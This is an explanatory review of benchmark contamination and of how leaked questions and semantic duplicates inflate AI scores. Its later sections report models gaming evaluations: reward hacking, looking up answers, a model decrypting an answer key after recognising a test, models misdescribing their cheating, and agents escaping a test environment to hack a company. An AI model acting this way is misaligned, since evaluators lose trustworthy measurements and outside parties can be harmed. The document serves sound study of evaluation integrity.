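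ConStat, a method from 2024, compares the suspect model with reference models to allow for differences in difficulty between the original and rewritten questions. Suppose the suspect falls from 80% to 65% on the rewritten questions, while reference models that also scored 80% on the originals fall to 75%. The rewriting probably accounts for about 5 points of the suspect's drop, which leaves 10 to explain. ConStat tests whether such a gap is larger than chance would produce. A significant gap shows that part of the score does not carry over to equivalent questions. This matters more for judging a jump in scores than whether the questions leaked. The cause could be a leak or something else, such as heavy practice on one style of question. ConStat will miss a leak if the reference models saw the questions too, or if the suspect learned the solutions well enough to recognise them in any wording.

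Song and colleagues proposed a more unusual test. Several copies of a model each rewrite a question, leaving out useful details and adding irrelevant ones, and another copy answers from their combined notes. When a model scored higher with these notes than with one faithful copy of the question, Song and colleagues suspected that the notes had helped it recall leaked material. A simpler explanation is that several copies had worked on the question instead of one, and the notes may have included some of their reasoning. The test also used only 100 questions.

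### Detection in reasoning models

Most leading models now learn to reason at length before answering, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training strengthens the successful ones. *LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak et al., 2026) explains that this training rewards whole answers and does not directly raise the probability of particular texts, so detection methods that look for unusually probable text become unreliable.

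*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten detection methods on models deliberately trained on half of the questions in six benchmarks. Some methods worked fairly well at first but became much weaker after the models went through reinforcement learning, although the models kept most of their inflated scores. When existing reasoning models were trained on the leaked questions in a final stage, most methods did little better than guessing. These models also became more confident on similar questions they had never seen, which made the leaked ones harder to identify. The experiments used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, so the results may differ for much larger ones.

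Methods designed to detect leaked test questions have had mixed results. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) proposed a method based on how uncertain a model is from token to token, but in tests by Shi and colleagues the method reached an AUC of 0.47, no better than chance. Gwak and colleagues examine the model's internal layers instead and report better detection than methods that use only its output. Outsiders cannot examine the internal layers of closed models, so the developers would have to run the test or grant access.

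### Comparing questions from before and after the cut-off

Evaluators can look for leaks without access to a model's probabilities by comparing its scores on problems from before and after its training cut-off, the date after which nothing was added to its training data. LiveCodeBench allows this comparison because it collects programming problems from competitions and records when each one appeared. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did worse on the later problems, and many researchers have taken such a drop as a sign that earlier problems leaked.

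Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, found that how scores change after a model's cut-off depends on how the questions are made. They had a language model write 1,643 multi-step questions based on theorems in mathematics and physics papers. Eight models scored on average 2.2 points higher on questions from papers published after their cut-offs. But on fill-in-the-blank questions made from the abstracts of papers in the same collection, scores were lower after the cut-offs.

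| Model | Change after cut-off, multi-step questions (physics) | Change after cut-off, fill-in-the-blank |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | +3.7 points | −0.7 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +5.1 points | −2.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | +2.5 points | −1.5 points |

The drops in the last column are small and are based on about 2,000 blanks. If half of those blanks were from later papers, the margin of error would be about 4 points. Three other models dropped by 3.5 to 5.3 points on another set of papers, which is somewhat better evidence.

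Zhang and colleagues had o4-mini rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems so that the same solutions still worked, and the clear fall in scores after the training cut-off disappeared. This weakens the case for using time splits as a general leak detector, because scores may not fall even if a test's source material was in the training data. But it also supports the suspicion that LiveCodeBench's earlier problems had leaked. If the later problems were simply harder, they should have stayed harder after rewriting. Familiarity with the original wording explains the disappearance better, unless rewriting changed the difficulty of the earlier and later problems by different amounts.

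A further experiment used 40 papers known to be in OLMo 2's training data. The researchers estimated which training documents had most influenced the model's answers. The source paper ranked first for 31 of the 40 fill-in-the-blank questions, but for only 7 of the 40 multi-step questions. A model that can apply a theorem it has read to a new problem has arguably learned something useful, so detection hasn't necessarily failed if scores on such questions don't fall.

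Time splits give false alarms when later questions are harder or ask about later events. Zhang and colleagues also tested models on news items from Wikipedia, where GPT-4o-mini was 7.6 points less accurate on items from after its training cut-off, and still 5.0 points less accurate when the questions were reworded. A model that had seen no leaked questions would also do worse on the later items, because it cannot know about events after its training.

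A fall in scores is therefore ambiguous, but the score on questions that first appeared after the cut-off is useful on its own. Those questions cannot have been in the training data, provided that the developer states the cut-off date correctly and the questions are not copies of older ones. The model must also have no web access during the test. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) warns of search-time contamination, in which an AI agent finds the questions and answers online while taking the test.

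## How much do leaked questions inflate scores?

Finding leaked questions in a model's training data does not show how much they raised its score, because the model may have seen many of them and gained little. The most direct way to measure the gain is to write new questions of the same kind, keep them private, and compare the model's scores on the old and new questions. A much lower score on the new questions suggests that leaks inflated the old score, if the new questions are no harder.

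### New problems in the style of GSM8K

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, the benchmark of grade-school word problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Scale AI, a company that produces data for AI developers, paid people to write new problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that took a given number of steps to solve. Other people then solved the 2,108 new problems without seeing the intended answers, and about a third were dropped because the answers differed. After further checks, the researchers formed GSM1k from 1,205 problems whose answers were about as large as GSM8K's, since models do worse with large numbers.

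They also checked whether GSM1k was as hard as GSM8K. Nineteen people who had not written any of the problems tried to pick out the one new problem among five and succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Another 14 people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes. A third check, using two language models that could not have seen GSM8K, shows very little because even the largest version of GPT-2 solved fewer than 1% of the problems in either set.

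| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 66.0% | 63.0% | −3.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.7% | 89.2% | −0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | +0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 |

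Yi-6B-Chat's fall of 8 points was the largest of all. For a model that scores about 80%, chance alone can produce a difference of 3 points, so only the first three falls in the table mean much. They are still large enough to change a ranking. Math-Shepherd, a small model trained for mathematics, was 2.4 points ahead of Claude 3 Opus on GSM8K and 7 points behind it on GSM1k. (Both of Claude's scores may be too low, because the grading program rejected correct answers in an unexpected format.)

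The drops also depended on the prompt. With a second prompt, whose worked examples did not come from GSM8K, Llama 3 8B Instruct dropped by only 2.3 points and Gemini 1.5 Pro by 3.5. DeepSeek-Math 7B scored 3.1 points higher on GSM1k than on GSM8K with the first prompt, but 6.4 points lower with the second. Its GSM8K score was 18.7% with the first prompt and 76.0% with the second, so it evidently performed well below its ability with the first. Zhang and colleagues found the same general pattern across model families with both prompts, but the figure for any single model is uncertain by several points.

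### Why the strongest models barely fell

The leading models of 2024 did about equally well on both sets. Their developers may have removed test questions from the training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough to solve the new problems even if they had seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no sign of inflation, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for its largest model alone.

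Simple arithmetic supports them. Leaked answers help only on questions that a model would otherwise get wrong. If a model can solve a share u of the questions unaided and remembers the answers to a share r, regardless of their difficulty, then

score = u + r × (1 − u)

A model that remembers 20% of the answers gains 10 points if it could have solved half the questions anyway, but only 1.4 points if it could have solved 93%. GPT-4o's fall of 0.2 points is therefore weak evidence that its training data were clean, but much better evidence that leaks hardly affected its score.

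The larger falls may also have causes other than leaks. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's test questions tended to have larger score drops on GSM1k, but the correlation was only 0.36, where 1 would be perfect. Math-Shepherd's score fell sharply even though it assigned the questions a fairly low probability. The Llemma models' scores barely fell, even though their published training data contain a few GSM8K problems. Developers can also inflate a score without a leak, for example by training on very similar problems or by choosing the version of a model that does best on the benchmark.

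Even the models whose scores fell most could solve many new problems. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, lost 6 points but still solved half the problems in GSM1k, almost as many as Llama 2 70B, which is more than 25 times its size.

### When the new test is harder

A drop in score on a new test is harder to interpret if its makers didn't match its difficulty to the old test's. Evaluators can correct for this, as ConStat does, by subtracting the drop of clean models with the same original score. If a suspect model drops 12 points and those clean models drop 9, only the remaining 3 points suggest that leaked questions inflated the original score. The original scores must match because a harder test lowers some models' scores more than others. A model that was already guessing on the old test, for example, can hardly score lower on the new one.

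Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024) built MMLU-CF to replace the multiple-choice test MMLU. They collected 2.7 million questions from more than 3,000 websites and reduced them to 20,000. They published half of these and keep the other half private. If a model later does much better on the public half, that half has probably leaked. In the first tests, each model's scores on the two halves were nearly always within a point of each other.

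GPT-4o scored 88.0% on MMLU and 73.4% on MMLU-CF. In their abstract, Zhao and colleagues present the low score as a sign that the new test is free of contamination, but they had also made the test harder on purpose. They had GPT-4o rate the difficulty of questions from 0 to 9 and mostly chose new questions rated around 6, whereas nearly a third of MMLU's questions were rated below 4. They then reworded the questions, shuffled the options, and replaced one option with "None of the other choices" in about half of the questions. They measured GPT-4o's score after each change.

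| Test | GPT-4o's score | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 88.0% | – |
| New questions, unaltered | 79.8% | −8.2 |
| Reworded | 78.6% | −1.2 |
| Options shuffled | 77.9% | −0.7 |
| Some options replaced | 73.4% | −4.5 |

Replacing options makes a question harder even for someone who has never seen it, so the last 4.5 points of the drop aren't evidence of a leak. Rewording and shuffling should have less effect on a model that understands the question, and together they lower the score by only 1.9 points. The first 8.2 points of the drop could come from harder questions, leaked MMLU questions, or both.

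Comparing models with similar MMLU scores gives a better idea of how much leaks contributed.

| Model | MMLU | MMLU-CF | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 82.0% | 68.9% | 13.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.8% | 65.5% | 16.3 |
| Qwen2 72B Instruct | 82.3% | 63.7% | 18.6 |

If Llama 3 70B had not been trained on leaked questions, 5.5 of Qwen2's 18.6 points and 3.2 of GPT-4o-mini's would be suspicious. But MMLU had been public for years, and Llama 3 may well have been trained on some of it, in which case this comparison would miss part of the inflation. Models can also differ in how well they handle an option like "None of the other choices", so even the 5.5 points may not come from leaks.

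MMLU-CF may also be contaminated. Its questions are reworded versions of questions from public websites, so a model's training data may contain the originals.

### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied how common semantic duplicates of test problems are in training data and how much they raise scores. They call training on such duplicates soft contamination. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, which are public, like those of its predecessor, OLMo 2. The search covered a 1% sample of the text from the model's main training and all the data from its later training on instructions and answers. For each test problem, they retrieved the most similar training items and had another language model judge whether each was a duplicate.

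They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a site that runs programming competitions. For example, one MBPP task is to turn a list that contains other lists into a single plain list, and the training data contained a different program that does the same thing, with its own explanation. They also counted a training item as a duplicate if it posed a harder problem whose solution would solve the test problem too.

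The researchers call these figures lower bounds because they searched only a small part of the main training text and their judge missed some duplicates. But the judge's false positives could make the figures too high. If a judge wrongly accepts just 1% of items, it will find at least one false duplicate for 63% of problems after 100 comparisons each. The researchers reduced this error by having a stronger model recheck the matches, but the 76% for CodeForces could still be too high. The MBPP figure is more reliable, since about 40% of the closest matches for a typical problem were duplicates.

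Developers' usual filters detect shared wording, so they remove very few of these items. The researchers ran several published filters on the duplicates they had found.

| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: shared run of 50 characters | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| GPT-3: shared run of 13 words or word pieces | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Olmo 3: full procedure | 5.8% | 0.1% |
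| Claude Opus 4.5: full procedure | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| All tested filters combined | 10.9% | 0.6% |

It is unclear whether developers should remove everything else. Programmers learn to flatten lists by reading programs that do it, and a model trained without any such examples would be worse at ordinary programming.

The search also found exact copies of about half of the test puzzles in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in the data for the last stage of Olmo 3's training. Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, and the researchers attribute this rise to the copies. An earlier stage without any copies had raised the score from 18% to 28.4%, so the larger gain had some other cause. Olmo's developers have since corrected the error.

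### What training on duplicates does to scores

Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect on scores with MuSR, a benchmark of long murder mysteries in which the reader must identify the killer. Each story is built on a set of logically connected facts, so they could make a semantic duplicate by generating a new story from the same facts. They trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of the 250 mysteries, with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, and tested it on both halves.

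Accuracy rose from 66% to about 86–88% on both the half with duplicates and the half without. Memorizing particular answers cannot explain this, because the model improved just as much on mysteries whose facts it had never seen. It had apparently learned to solve MuSR mysteries in general. Training on exact copies had the same effect, but training on the most similar non-duplicate items in Olmo's data barely changed the score.

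Tests like GSM1k use new problems in the same style as the old ones, so they can reveal memorisation but not practice in that style, which raises scores on both sets. Spiesberger and colleagues call this gain shallow generalisation if it extends to the rest of the benchmark but not to related benchmarks. It closely resembles the practice effect that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found on MMLU and GSM8K.

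However, the model in that experiment was trained only on duplicates, so a second experiment tried to use a realistic proportion. The researchers estimated from MBPP that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test problem. They took 10,000 ordinary training examples and replaced 500 of them with duplicates of 125 mysteries, four for each. They trained three models, one on this mixture, one on the same examples without duplicates, and one on a version with exact copies. The table gives accuracy on the other 125 mysteries after ten passes through the data.

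| Model | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies | Gain from semantic duplicates (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% | 11.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% | 11.4 |

Gains of 10 to 11 points would be enough to make one model look a generation newer than another. Olmo 3's gain comes partly from a decline in the comparison model, whose accuracy had been 57.4% halfway through training. Against that figure, the gain would be 5 points. The results for the two Qwen models are more convincing because their accuracy rose even without duplicates, but rose much more with them.

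The experiment used a realistic number of duplicates for each mystery, but one in every twenty training examples was a MuSR-style murder mystery. The estimate of a realistic number comes from simple programming tasks, which are common on the web, and the search found no duplicates of MuSR. The experiment therefore shows how duplicates of a common type of question could affect a score, but it doesn't measure how much leaks have raised published MuSR scores.

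### Did the gains carry over to other tests?

After the first experiment, the researchers also tested Olmo 3 on TrueDetective, another set of mysteries. Its score stayed between 28% and 30%. This could reflect shallow generalisation, but guessing would score about 24%, so TrueDetective may have been too hard for the model to show any improvement. In the second experiment, Qwen3 improved modestly on it.

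The control for the logic puzzles was a set of school science questions, where nobody would expect much transfer from logic puzzles. Semantic duplicates also did not raise the ZebraLogic score, and one version lowered it by almost 9 points, so there was little gain to transfer.

The results were different for programming. Training on semantic duplicates of half of MBPP's tasks raised accuracy on the other half from 46.4% to 53.6%, and on HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%. This training evidently taught the model something useful about short programs in general. Training on exact copies raised the MBPP score mostly on the copied tasks and did not help on HumanEval.

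Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that their controls are weak evidence against transfer, and recommend choosing controls that come from the same field and on which the model scores well above chance. They conclude that benchmark gains are confounded, and so partly shallow, but not illusory. Their evidence supports this cautious conclusion. It shows that a developer who filters out copied wording can still get an inflated score, but it can't show how large the inflation is in leading models, whose training data are secret and far larger.

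### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

In 2026, the best-known programming benchmark was abandoned, partly because of suspected leaks. SWE-bench tests whether models can fix bugs from 12 public Python projects, using hidden tests to check that each fix works and breaks nothing else. Some of these hidden tests were unfair, so OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and released 500 of them in August 2024. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented these 500 tasks as a more reliable measure of the ability to solve real software problems.

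Eighteen months later, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which raised the question of whether the models' limitations caused the remaining failures. Engineers examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%).

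In 49 of these tasks, the tests required details that the description did not mention. One test required a function named "get_annotation", so a working solution that used another name would fail. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with, because the engineers didn't examine the others. But 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the 500, so a model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%, and the best models were already close to that.

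OpenAI also found that models had memorized some of the tasks. It used GPT-5 to prompt three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with up to 15 attempts per task to elicit memorized details. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so, with correct line numbers, when given little more than a task's number. Because GPT-5 had access to the correct fixes, its prompts could have contained hints, so a second model checked the strongest cases for them.

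These two problems interact because a model that has memorized the original fix can also reproduce the details that the hidden tests require, so leaks help most on tasks that are otherwise nearly impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an "edit_only" setting that the task description didn't clearly specify. The model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the setting from the software's release notes. If memorization explained all 31 successes, it would have added about 6 points to the model's score.

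That figure is rough. The model may have guessed some of the details from the surrounding code, and a programmer could legitimately know a program's release notes. Leaks may also have helped on tasks with fair tests, which would add to the 6 points. OpenAI did not publish how often the models remembered a fix or how many points this added. Its conclusion that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful progress is plausible for small gains near the top but does not follow for the earlier climb to 75%.

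The Decoder points to a possible strategic motive, since leaked questions can make rival models look better. But the published examples include OpenAI's own model, and the tasks are public, so anyone can check the flaws in the tests.

### How the successor fared

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Scale AI had built it with harder tasks, 731 of them public, in four programming languages. Under the same questioning, models recalled far fewer details, and none could recite a complete fix. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, also adopted the benchmark for its public dashboard. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* calls the benchmark a clearer signal of advanced programming ability.

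OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after five months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In a later audit, AI agents supervised by a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and experienced engineers, with five reviewing each task, identified 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

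Even so, broken tasks cannot explain all of the 57-point rise. A score of 23.3% corresponds to 170 solved tasks and 80.3% to 587. The engineers' higher count of broken tasks leaves 482 sound ones. In the case least favourable to real progress, the earlier model solved only sound tasks and the later one solved every broken task.

| | All 731 tasks | 482 sound tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier best score | 170 solved (23%) | at most 170 solved (35%) |
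| Later best score | 587 solved (80%) | at least 338 solved (70%) |

The share of sound tasks solved must therefore have at least roughly doubled. Some of that increase could come from remembered solutions or a better set-up, so the gain in ability may be smaller.

The later model must also have passed at least 105 of the 249 broken tasks. The engineers named lenient tests, which an incomplete solution could pass, as the main fault in only about 69 of the broken tasks. So at least 36 of the model's passes were on tasks with other main faults, such as tests that demanded unstated details. The model may have guessed or remembered these details, or the engineers may have wrongly classed some usable tasks as broken.

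AI developers have themselves found signs of memorisation on SWE-bench Pro. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that when OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 in April, it attached a note about evidence of memorisation to the model's SWE-bench Pro score. Anthropic reported, when it announced Claude Opus 4.7, that its own checks had flagged some problems in both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Ganhotra wants every published score to come with an audit trail, including a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark. Outsiders cannot calculate such a score for SWE-bench Pro from OpenAI's audit, because OpenAI has not published which tasks it considers broken.

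## What if the model exploits the grader or the test environment?

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis called DeepSWE, which concluded that Claude Opus models obtained 18% to 25% of their SWE-bench Pro passes by recovering existing solutions from the test environment. Cleaner training data would not have prevented this, because the models found the solutions during the test.

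### How a model can pass without doing the task

An agent, a model that uses tools, can run programs, open files and often search the web. The grader usually checks only the end result, such as whether a program passes its tests, so a model can pass by looking up a published solution or tampering with the grader. Evaluators also call this kind of cheating "reward hacking", often without implying that the model meant to deceive.

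Training may encourage models to exploit the grader or the test environment. In reinforcement learning, exploiting a loophole in a training task earns the same reward as solving the task honestly, so training strengthens that behaviour. Hamin and Edelman warn that models may carry such habits into their evaluations.

Loopholes are common. Kouremetis and colleagues cite BenchJack, a study whose researchers could exploit most of ten well-known agent benchmarks to get near-perfect scores without solving a single task. Because the attack was deliberate, it doesn't show how often models cheat in ordinary test runs. Evaluators have to read the transcripts of those runs to find out.

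### Reading the transcripts

A transcript records a model's messages and actions during a task. Transcripts are long, so evaluators usually have another model read them first. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared this approach with human review on programming tasks. The reviewing model was highly effective at detecting unambiguous cheating, and adding hidden tests improved detection very little.

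Kouremetis and colleagues, most of whom work at the security company Dreadnode, reviewed transcripts in four stages:

1. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the whole transcript and labels any cheating.
2. A simple program searches for known signs of cheating, because the judge tended to overlook them in transcripts of more than 100 messages.
3. Where the two disagree, the judge looks at the action again in context.
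4. A person settles the remaining disagreements and spot-checks the less certain verdicts.

Whether an action is cheating depends on the context. In a hacking exercise, the model is supposed to read a secret file on the target server, but reading one on its own test machine is cheating. The team did not measure the judge's accuracy separately beforehand. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also one of the models tested, and it had the second-lowest cheating rate. Several other Claude models had high rates, so the judge probably didn't favour the whole family.

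Asking the model whether it cheated is much less reliable. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model AISI checked, including Claude Mythos Preview, attempted to cheat in some cybersecurity tasks. When AISI asked the models about it afterwards, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. Some models may have misunderstood the rules. AISI treats the cheating rates it detected as lower bounds.

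### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11 hours or 270?

Cheating can make a score meaningless. The clearest case concerns the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long a human expert takes to complete tasks at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes, and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

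To estimate a horizon, METR runs a model several times on each task. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, it then fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write such a curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If k is 1, this rearranges to h = t × P / (1 − P). A model that completes half of all 8-hour tasks then has a horizon of 8 hours. At 80% the horizon is 32 hours, and at 95% it is 152. The real calculation estimates k and uses all the tasks at once, but it has the same weakness. When a model does well on the longest tasks, reclassifying a few runs can multiply its horizon.

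In June 2026, METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In some runs, for example, the model extracted hidden information about the tests or the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
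| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) had estimated the usual uncertainty at about a factor of two in each direction, and somewhat more for the latest models. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

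METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* says the tasks take people from a few minutes to a day, so 270 hours is an extrapolation far beyond them. Excluding the cheating runs left no data for several informative long tasks. Excluding them could also bias the result upwards if a model cheats mainly when it is stuck, because the remaining runs would be the ones that were going well.

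Counting every detected cheating run as a failure probably makes the 11.3-hour figure too low, since the model might have done some of those tasks honestly. But any cheating that METR missed counts as success and pushes the figure up, so it isn't quite a safe minimum.

METR therefore turned to benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. That is a reasonable overall judgement, but it is weak evidence against an unusual jump in capability. Cheating may also have inflated OpenAI's scores, and arguing from the trend largely means assuming that nothing unusual has happened.

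METR has since revised its measurements. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results in November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks. These reduce the need to extrapolate, but they don't prevent cheating.

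### Dreadnode's audit of Cybench

Kouremetis and colleagues used Cybench, a benchmark of security puzzles in which a model must find a hidden string by exploiting a weakness in a system. They gave 22 models 23 puzzles of medium difficulty under three sets of instructions and reviewed all 1,518 transcripts. When the instructions did not mention cheating, the models passed 210 times, a rate of 41.5%. They cheated in 78 of those passes, mostly by searching the web for published solutions. Counting only passes with no sign of cheating, the rate was 26.1%.

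Earlier estimates were far lower. Hamin and Edelman's organisation had found cheating in about 0.3% of Cybench logs, compared with 15% of Dreadnode's attempts (78 cheated passes out of 506 attempts). A study called Meerkat had found cheating in 3.4% of successful attempts, compared with 37% of Dreadnode's passes.

Even so, the gap is very large, and much of it may come from the test conditions and the definition of cheating. Dreadnode gave the models web search and, in this part of the study, did not forbid looking up solutions. The reviewers also counted any search for a puzzle's solution as cheating, even if it found nothing useful. The models may therefore have solved some of the 78 passes themselves after an unsuccessful search.

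The other two sets of instructions give a better estimate of what the models can do without cheating. One told the models to solve the puzzles legitimately and not to look up the answers. The other added a list of forbidden actions and a warning of automatic failure. The table shows passes, with those achieved without cheating in brackets.

| Model | No instruction | Told not to cheat | Threatened with failure |
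|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 (15) | 17 (12) | 18 (17) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 (8) | 20 (20) | 14 (14) |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 (2) | 11 (9) | 8 (7) |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 (15) | 17 (17) | 16 (16) |
| All models | 41.5% (26.1%) | 42.2% (36.0%) | 36.6% (34.4%) |

(The middle column leaves out one model, whose run was invalid.) When told not to cheat, the models solved 36.0% of the puzzles honestly. That is closer to the original pass rate of 41.5% than to the 26.1% that remained after the reviewers removed the cheated passes. So on average, counting cheating as failure distorted the result more than ignoring it did.

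The effect was largest for Claude Opus 4.8, whose honest solves rose from 8 to 20. Each model attempted each puzzle only once per condition, and Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that chance can shift a model's result by about four puzzles. The increase of 12 is well outside that range, but many of the other differences in the table are not.

An evaluator comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with the older Opus 4.6 could reach different conclusions from these results, depending on the prompt and on whether all passes count or only honest solves. Without instructions, Opus 4.8 has about as many passes as Opus 4.6 (19 to 20) but far fewer honest solves (8 to 15). When told not to cheat, Opus 4.8 is far ahead, 20 to 12. Under the threat of failure it is slightly behind, but that difference may be noise.

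Instructions did not stop all the cheating. Eight models still had cheated passes in the strictest condition. Web cheating fell from 161 cases to 25, but cases of searching the test environment for answers rose from 15 to 20. Kouremetis and colleagues recommend closing the loopholes, for instance by cutting off internet access and using unpublished puzzles.

### Scoring an exploit

If a score is meant to measure an ability, counting an exploit as a success is wrong because the exploit doesn't demonstrate that ability. Counting it as a failure assumes that the model would have failed without the shortcut, and nobody knows whether it would have. The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again.

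The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) describes an incident on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being evaluated, identified the benchmark and decrypted its answer key. Anthropic then improved its detection methods and corrected the scores in the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks.

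It handled two set-ups differently. For a single agent, it marked three newly discovered "unintended solutions" as wrong, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. For a team of agents, it found 11 such solutions, blocked the leaks and reran the questions. The agents got 8 of the 11 right again, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 as wrong would have lowered the score by about 0.9 points instead of 0.24.

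The corrections are tiny, and BrowseComp remained a usable measure of how well the model finds information. But the incident may reveal more about the model's abilities than the score does, because recognising a test and getting past the protection on its answers takes initiative and technical skill that looking up a published solution doesn't require.

The ability to exploit a grader or test environment may be the most important finding for risk assessment. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. An evaluator who recorded only a failed test would have missed a successful attack on a real company. An exploit like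 this is worth reporting separately, as evidence of a different capability.

### Do the newest models cheat less?

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat. The results come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. Its reward hacking benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant.

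| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The headline comparison is with rival companies' models rather than earlier models from the same companies, so it is poor evidence that cheating has declined over time. Google's results do suggest a decline, since both Gemini 4 models cheated much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but these models may differ in more than their generation. The exact rates also depend on a small number of scenarios. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would score 0.8%.

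Cheating rates from different studies also can't be combined to show a trend. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a 14.1% cheating rate for GPT-5.4 in AISI's tests. In Dreadnode's audit, the same model attempted to cheat on 57%, 30% or 9% of the puzzles, depending on the instructions.

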